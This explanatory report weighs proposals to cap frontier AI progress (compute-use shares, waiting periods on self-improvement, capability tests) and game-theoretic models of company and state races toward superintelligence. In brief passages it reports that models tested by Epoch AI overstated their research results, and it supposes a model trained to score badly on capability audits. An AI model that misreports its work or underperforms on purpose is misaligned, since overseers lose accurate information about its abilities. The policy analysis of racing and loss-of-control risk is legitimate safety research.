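Customers gain immediately because the company has more chips to serve them. The gain shrinks as they miss out on better models and disappears after about 14.5 months. Over the first 18 months they still receive about 2% more in total, but over the full 22 months they receive about 22% less.

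Almost all of that loss comes in the last four months, when the full-speed company would already be selling AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. People who want to limit superintelligence don't want anyone to sell such a system yet. If they are right, customers lose little they should have had, but if the company could control the system, the loss is real and large.

The exact percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, including the starting split. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at most 38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. A 70% minimum would force Anthropic to more than double that share. It could probably sell much of the extra capacity, since it says demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply.

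Growth in compute also undermines this line. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a company that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. At that growth rate, 5% of a company's compute after 20 months would equal 50% of its compute at the start. By Gan's equation, a company that cuts research from 50% to 5% of its compute would finish in about 33 months, only 15 months later than if it had made no cut.

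A developer could get around the limits by having a customer use its model to generate training data and then buying the data back, so the AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data. Because safety research overlaps with capability research, the group also assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capability as much as another 5% devoted directly to it, doubling the effective share for capability research. The group acknowledges that fixed shares slow progress mainly at lower levels of capability, whereas the extra time would be most valuable near the end.

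### By the speed of self-improvement

The newest proposal restricts how quickly one model can help build the next. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included a speed limit on self-improvement in an outline for legislation. Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

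This line interferes least with sales. Anthropic's pledge covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so the company could sell a new model or use it for safety research on the first day. An auditor checking compliance would need to know when training ended and which model did which work afterwards. A company might be tempted to use an unfinished version before the waiting period began, so a law would have to define the end of training. The law would also have to bind customers, because otherwise a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for capability research while its maker waited.

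The larger problem is that research continues during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait delayed it by only 126 days, because the company could keep working with its previous AI, which was only slightly worse.

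Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14-day pledge as hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Waiting periods of a few months are much shorter than that.

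A longer wait would be more effective. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research. The public would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for that work. The rule would hinder companies little if self-improvement turned out to be slow, since a nine-month-old model would be nearly as useful as a new one, and would hinder them most if progress was fast. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research.

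Regulators could also try to limit the rate of improvement. Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold based on this rate, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as evidence that it already had.

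*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of a doubling, which used a different baseline, had a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. With measurements this uncertain, a regulator could not tell whether a company was at 1.3, well within a legal limit of 2, or at 3, far over it, even after months of access to the company.

### The case against any line

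Critics can reasonably object that all these proposals try to divide a single activity. Frontier developers sell general models that their own researchers also use. An agent that can find bugs in a bank's software can also find them in the code used to train the next model.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to company figures reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That includes code for ordinary products, so it does not measure research. A closer measure is Anthropic's estimate, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate.

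Models did much worse when Epoch AI tested whether they could invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch asked them to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

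These findings are compatible, because a model can speed up research without having the best ideas. Most projects involve a lot of programming and running experiments, and AI can do much of this work while people choose the direction. Epoch AI's results suggest that recursive self-improvement without people had not arrived by October 2026. But they do not help much with drawing a line, because the skill that already speeds up AI research is ordinary software engineering, which customers also pay for.

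The two activities are also linked financially, because sales pay for more chips. Gan's model omits this link by assuming that compute grows at the same rate however much the company sells. But a company that had to devote 70% of its chips to customers might earn more and buy more chips, so the 5% it used for research would be a share of a larger total.

The objection most weakens rules that sort models into safe and dangerous kinds, including Aguirre's three properties and Forethought's test of purpose. A compute cap avoids it, because inspectors do not need to know what a model is for. Limits on how compute is used or on self-improvement avoid part of it, because they allow the same model to do one job and not another. But someone still has to classify the jobs, and the company has most of the information and an interest in having its work classified as "customer service" or "safety".

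### What would be the AI equivalent of enrichment?

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons also share a technology, the centrifuges that enrich uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Enriching uranium to 4% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to make it weapons-grade.

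Governments can still draw a line for uranium because inspectors can measure the enrichment of a sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched, and the 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment and a stockpile of 300 kilograms. These limits have a physical basis, since no bomb design, however clever, works with reactor fuel, and enriching the fuel further takes equipment and time.

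Aguirre likens large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. But training compute is more like the work centrifuges do than the enrichment level of the uranium they produce. An inspector can use it to measure how much effort went into a model, but algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of compute yields a more capable model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) extends the nuclear comparison to institutions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. In the paper's AI version, access to advanced chips would be a key incentive to join. But reactor fuel is a safer reward than chips. A country has to enrich the fuel further before it can build a bomb, while a chip supplied for serving customers may be just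 as good for training a more dangerous model.

The closest equivalent to enrichment would be a measurement of the finished model, such as how much AI research it can do without people. Epoch AI's test is a small example, since it compares what a model invents with what a person invented. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure capability with a broad index that includes private questions, perhaps with more weight on AI research. A company might train its model to score badly, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks and seeing whether its score jumped.

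No known test score works like the 20% enrichment line for uranium, marking a level below which a model could not contribute to runaway self-improvement. A model's score can also rise after the test if someone gives it better software or lets it run longer on each problem. Inspectors can find uranium enriched to 60% before anyone has built a bomb, but by the time a test shows that a model can improve itself, the model already exists and someone could copy it. A limit based on capability would therefore have to sit well below the dangerous level, and a wider margin would rule out more commercial products.

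## Why do AI companies hurry when a disaster would hurt them too?

Governments would hardly need a limit if companies slowed down by themselves as the danger grew. Companies seem to have good reason to do so, because a disaster that harmed everyone would also ruin the company responsible and its investors. Anthropic clearly knows this, since it repeated the leaked prospectus's warning of catastrophe when it filed publicly for its share sale in October 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the same filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. The 14-day wait it adopted in November is a small exception.

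### The pressure to stay in front

Customers notice when a rival's model is better. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considered this poor growth and blamed it partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models at a time when OpenAI's were impressive. Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on compute, and it can pay only if sales keep growing quickly. The commitment equals about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and six times the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand.

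Investors are counting on that growth too. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic was aiming for more than $2 trillion. These valuations make sense only if the market grows much larger and both companies are still among its leaders.

Anthropic has unusual protection against impatient shareholders. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), its seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Outside investors therefore cannot force it to move faster by voting, but they can refuse to put in more money, which it may well need to meet its $800 billion of commitments.

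Anthropic's plans also tie its sales to the race for superintelligence. Mowshowitz describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic is right, a company that gave up self-improvement for safety's sake would eventually lose its customers.

The need to recruit also pushes companies to hurry, because good researchers want to work with the best models and plenty of chips. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists talent among the rewards for being first, along with market share, data and influence over standards.

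Many people in the industry also believe that if they slowed down, a less careful company would take the lead, though every company can believe that it is the careful one. This belief can be a sound reason to compete. Suppose a careful company's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival's has a 20% chance. If the careful company competes and wins half the time, the overall risk is 15%, which is lower than the 20% risk if it stays out. But competition may make both companies hurry. If that raised their risks to 15% and 30%, the overall risk would be 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

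### Who bears the danger

A company that speeds up keeps the extra customers, money and recruits, but everyone shares the danger. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. The hazard externality is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others, which that developer therefore does not count when deciding how fast to go.

The problem also exists for smaller harms. When someone uses an AI system to fake intimate images, the victim suffers psychological and social harm, and the developer does not pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as an example of a market failure, and notes that a company may lose customers to a less cautious one if it delays a release for more testing. In a catastrophe, the gap between the developer's loss and everyone else's is far wider, because a company worth $2 trillion can lose at most $2 trillion,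 whether everyone else loses $3 trillion or $100 trillion.

Anthropic's IPO filing contains 69,800 words about risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to the rest of the world. That is normal for a prospectus, which is meant to inform investors of what they could lose.

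### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how far competitors might cut safety when a disaster would hurt them all. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

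A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

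s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity lower safety. A larger μ raises safety because ability then matters more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's ability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, the highest safety level at which it still wins. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster.

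The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any ability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams that know they are weak, or know that a rival is close, cut safety the most. But when ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own. More teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut safety and the winner among five is rarely weak.

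A company that thinks its rivals are reckless, or would misuse their power, has a high e. When public rankings put the top two companies a point apart, their situation resembles the model's case of full information and a small Δ. However, each team in the model chooses its safety level once, whereas real companies can watch one another and adjust for years.

### How much danger a company accepts to save a month

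*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors to Gan's earlier model. In that model, a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. What would make a company willing to take one month longer?

The answer depends on how much the month reduces the danger. Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39.

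A delay reduces danger because safety research continues, so companies know more about controlling each new level of capability when they reach it. It also adds some danger, because people spend longer with models that are already risky. V is the net cut in cumulative hazard when every company takes one more month. The other symbols are:

- N is the number of companies, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which profit loses value by arriving later. Gan uses 0.25%, or about 3% a year.
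- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. Each surviving company has a business of equal value, and the prize is worth three such businesses, so π = 0.5.
- κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds. Each month ahead multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(κ). With κ = 0.075, a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55% instead of 33%.

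Under a common rule, all three companies take the extra month together. Nobody falls behind, so the only downside is that profits arrive a month later. The companies accept the delay if V is at least r, which is 0.25%.

A racing company decides alone, and for it the calculation has three steps:

1. It loses r because its profits arrive a month later.
2. Its odds of winning the prize fall, which costs it another κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. With these numbers that is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 / 3, or 2.5%, so the total cost is 2.75%.
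3. Only its own models become less dangerous. They create one Nth of the hazard, so the month cuts the total by V/N instead of V.

The company therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Gan rounds this to 8.3%, which is 33 times what the companies would demand under a common rule. The hazard externality enters at the third step. A company that slows down protects its rivals' businesses as much as its own, but it bears the whole loss from slowing down itself.

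In the model, three racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%. Each company then uses only 0.06% of its compute for capability research, but compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months each has almost 2,900 times as much as it started with. At that point, 0.06% is more than three times the research compute it would have used at the start of a full-speed race.

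Companies could also agree to a rule that delays them by no more than 12 months. The best such rule would put 7.7% of compute into research, take 30 months and leave a 47% probability of catastrophe. None of these rules is necessarily best for the public, because the calculation leaves out the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner.

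### The prize and the shared danger

Racing companies take more risk than coordinated ones because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. How much of the extra risk is attributed to the prize depends on which of these two causes one removes first.

If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed could not affect who won, companies would cut research to 0.33% of their compute and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. That drop is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91%. If each company instead first had to take into account all the danger it created, it would still use 3.1% of its compute for research, and the risk would be 33%. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the 69 points. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

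The order of the causes matters because they multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger in effect triples the weight it gives to every benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning the prize.

Gan also recalculated everything for a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
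| Monthly cut in hazard a racing company demands | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. This matters for policy because making companies liable for damage would address the externality, while an agreement to share the winner's profits would address the contest.

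If the risk of disaster from a full-speed race is below about 11.8%, impatience and the externality are enough to make companies devote more than half of their compute to research, even without a prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI have been 5–10%, but Gan expects a full-speed race to be more dangerous than these general estimates suggest.

### What one company can achieve alone

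Suppose one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two remain free to choose their own pace. They slow from 50% to 35%, because each is now more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a disaster. The overall risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction if all three were held to the same limit. A less drastic cut to 10% achieves a similar share, 30%, of the benefit of a common 10% limit.

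A company that dropped out would help more, at least in the model. Two racing companies put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% risk, while four or five put in the maximum of 95% and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may race less hard as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

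More safety effort reduces risk less than one would hope, because companies respond by speeding up. If every company had to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. The same safety share under a common rule would bring the risk down to 4%. Companies also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if they kept the same research share, but they increase that share, so the risk falls only to 66%. The White House Accord, which calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, leaves the incentive to race in place.

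The result for 25% safety effort also shows a weakness of the model. Companies use 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. No real company could do this for long, but the model ignores income from sales, so its companies lose nothing by doing it.

Surprisingly, if every company open-sourced its capability findings immediately, the companies would slow down to the same average research share as under the common rule, without anybody forcing them to. No company could get ahead, so research would bring no competitive advantage. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so the danger it added and the time it saved would grow in the same proportion.

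In practice, a company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Foreign competitors can also read the published findings. Gan's analysis covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI, so it leaves out deliberate misuse of a published model. The result therefore supports sharing findings among rivals much more strongly than it supports releasing the weights of dangerous models to everyone.

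### How far to trust these numbers

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the most important one. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then assumed that racing companies choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and calculated that the strength of the contest, κ, must be 0.075 for them to do so. At that research share, one more month would cut the hazard by 8.3%. Impatience and the externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of that cut, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest.

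But companies may also hurry because their leaders think the risk is far below 75%. A chief executive who thought it was 5% would race hard even without a prize, and the calculation would wrongly count the effect of that optimism as an effect of competition. A rule covering all companies would still slow such a company down, but better evidence about the danger might too.

The case for delay also depends on what safety researchers achieve with the extra time. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models, and neither companies that raced nor companies that coordinated would slow down.

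Gan lists further limits. In the model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot react to its rivals. Safety effort is fixed, the companies are identical, and the danger ends when the period does. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, a 50% research share is not a stable choice, however strong the contest. The main comparison still holds in a slower race. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and cuts the risk from 75% to 4%.

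### Could companies slow down by watching each other?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can react to each other by choosing their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies' AI stays within the level of capability that current safety knowledge covers. Once the leader exceeds that level, a disaster can end both companies' profits, and the hazard can grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

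A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. What happens depends on the effective hazard, which condenses the danger of racing forever into a single constant rate:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
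- If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing no longer makes sense even against a rival that never slows down.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 times its initial profit rate. It would earn 0.3448 times that rate if it kept racing, so it races. But by their formulas, two level companies that both kept pace with safety would each earn 0.4 times that rate. Both companies want to slow down, but each will do so only if it is confident that the other will too.

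In that middle range, companies need assurance more than compulsion, which is a more hopeful result than Gan's. In Gan's model, a company that promised to slow down would gain by breaking its promise, because its rivals choose their research shares once and cannot punish it. If two companies can react to each other, the prospect of a renewed race may be enough to keep both to a safe pace. Several heads of AI companies supported the idea of slowing down together in September 2026, as one would expect in the middle range, though such support is easy to voice.

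The threat works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, but a developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a lag L. A company that breaks its word gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, restraint can survive only up to a maximum lag. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

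This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use the knowledge only to judge how much safety to sacrifice. A company that can respond to its rival's actions can also use it to keep an agreement. Real developers can respond, but it is less certain that they could do so in time if AI were improving quickly.

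In this model, danger is low if it is small compared with the companies' own gains. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as harm, so companies may race despite a risk that is intolerable to everyone else. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more companies make the race riskier, but for a different reason. In its model, companies share a fixed pool of resources, and each divides its share between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the more of the pool goes to speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, each additional company has its own compute. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because both models reach it, though both assume a large reward for being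 first.

When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. UChicago Harris is the public policy school where two of the authors work.

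Suppose a disaster would cost a company 100 and winning safely would bring it 50. If its two rivals race without it, the risk of disaster is 40%, so staying out is worth −40. If it joins, the risk rises to 42%, but it has a one in three chance of winning if there is no disaster. Joining is worth −42 + 0.58 × 50/3, or about −32, so the company joins, even though it would be better off if nobody raced. Its leaders could sincerely warn the public about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on the next model.

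Restricting resources does not always reduce risk. More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of companies. Below that number, extra resources can reduce the danger because some of them go to safety. This would favour fewer developers with enough money to be careful, which is hard to reconcile with the usual aims of competition policy.

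They also expect that if one company credibly committed to going slowly, its rivals would slow down too. Gan finds this less reliable. When N companies are nearly level, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times as much as an ordinary surviving business. With three companies the threshold is 3, which is the value Gan assumed for the prize, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

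### When competition makes AI safer

Competition gives companies a reason to prevent failures that harm their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a developer that sells access to its model to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model is unsafe, and they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. A bank, for example, has good reason to pay extra for a model that won't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay extra to prevent a global catastrophe, since its competitors would get the same protection without paying.

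Companies may even wait too long to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may hold back so that its rivals discover the dangers and bear the losses. Companies release too early when being first brings a large advantage, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. Frontier developers train their models in much the same way, so they are more likely to release too early than too late.

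## When does a country gain more from a limit than from a race?

Governments face much the same choice as companies, but no court or regulator can hold both sides to a promise. A country that loses the race could also lose far more than market share, since its rival might use superintelligence to dominate it. Whether a limit is the better choice depends on how bad defeat and disaster would each be, how much racing raises the chance of disaster, and what each government expects the other to do.

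### A two-country example

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The winner of a race gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits of AI and get 50 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is also worth 50 on average. A disaster takes 1,000 from each country, whoever caused it. Its probability is q if one country races, 1.5q if both do, and zero if neither does.

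A country that races alone can therefore expect 100 − 1,000q, and its rival −1,000q. If both race, each can expect 50 − 1,500q.

| What one country can expect | q = 2% | q = 7% | q = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −20 | −70 | −150 |
| Both race | 20 | −55 | −175 |

At 2%, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. So both race and get 20 each, though they would get 50 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back gains even more by racing.

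At 7%, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does (50 against 30) but to race if its rival races (−55 against −70). This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Neither side wants to break a limit that the other keeps, but each may race out of fear that the other will.

At 15%, a country does best by holding back, whether or not its rival races. If the rival races, the country expects to lose 150 by holding back and 175 by racing too.

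The game changes at 5% and again at 10%. At 5%, racing alone is worth exactly as much as sharing. At 10%, the extra danger that a second racer creates costs it 500q, or 50, which is all it can expect to gain by competing. Between those points, the better choice depends on p, the probability that the rival holds back. A country should hold back if:

p > 10%/q − 1

The more dangerous the race is, the less a country needs to trust its rival for a limit to be the better choice. At q = 6%, it must be at least 67% sure that its rival will comply. That threshold falls to 43% at q = 7% and 11% at q = 9%.

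Fear of the rival, by contrast, makes a country less willing to hold back first. Suppose a government values defeat at −400 instead of 0. If its rival holds back, racing still stops being worthwhile when q reaches 5%, because the government can't lose to a country that isn't racing. But if its rival races, holding back is now the better choice only when q is above 50%. At q = 7%, the government would have to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. An official who dreads domination by Beijing can therefore sincerely want a limit that both sides keep and still refuse to go first.

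### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) works out similar thresholds for a more detailed model. Two states, one of which may be ahead, choose once between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control. A state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then completely safe, so "pausing" here is closer to very careful development than to a ban.

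A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. An escape costs both states C. The other quantities are:

- s is the safety of a racing state's AI, here 0.85.
- σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner.
- B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost a state gets from racing against a rival that pauses. With σ = 0.1, it raises the chance of winning between equals from 50% to 82%.
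- L is the state's probability of losing if both make the same choice.

A state whose rival pauses should pause too if:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

It should pause even if its rival races when:

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The table applies these formulas. In the last two rows, the front-runner's lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by skipping precautions.

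| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Front-runner, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any | 1.4 |
| Laggard, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, two equal states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9 times, both pause without needing to trust each other, and between those values they face a trust dilemma. An unequal contest can turn out differently. If C is 2, the front-runner pauses whatever happens and the laggard races anyway, hoping to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If the United States is ahead, the harder task would be persuading China to stop, and China might want a share of the benefits in return.

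They describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that this uncertainty favours a pause. In their equations, however, somebody always wins. A larger σ favours a pause because it reduces how much a state can improve its odds by skipping precautions, so the result has little bearing on a world in which superintelligence might be impossible.

Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium is limited now, but expect it to grow as governments come to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so official concern has not risen steadily.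 Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. This is a reason for caution about their reading of the trend, though it does not affect the algebra.

### When fear of defeat makes waiting worthless

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (draft of May 2026), Tan argues that a worse disaster would not deter a race. In ordinary investment theory, a company facing an expensive and uncertain project often does best to wait, because it avoids the loss if the technology fails. Waiting does not protect the company in this way when somebody else's failure would ruin it too.

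Two states in Tan's model are ready to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI works as intended and is worth V, of which the state that deploys second gets a share S. Otherwise both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), a state should go first whenever πV is greater than I.

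If V = 100, D = 1,000, π = 90% and I = 10, deploying is worth 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, while letting the rival deploy is worth −100. The state therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from about 11 to 122. If a disaster were ten times as bad, it would run from about 11 to 1,122.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, it would rather deploy an AGI worth nothing (a payoff of −110) than let the rival go first (−200).

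### Why the two models disagree

Roussel and colleagues' model and Tan's model differ mainly in what happens when a state waits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the rival might wait too, and even if it doesn't, the state that waits may still win with a safe AI. Between equal states with σ = 0.2, the risk is 15% if both race and about 10% if only one does. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so one state's restraint does not reduce the risk.

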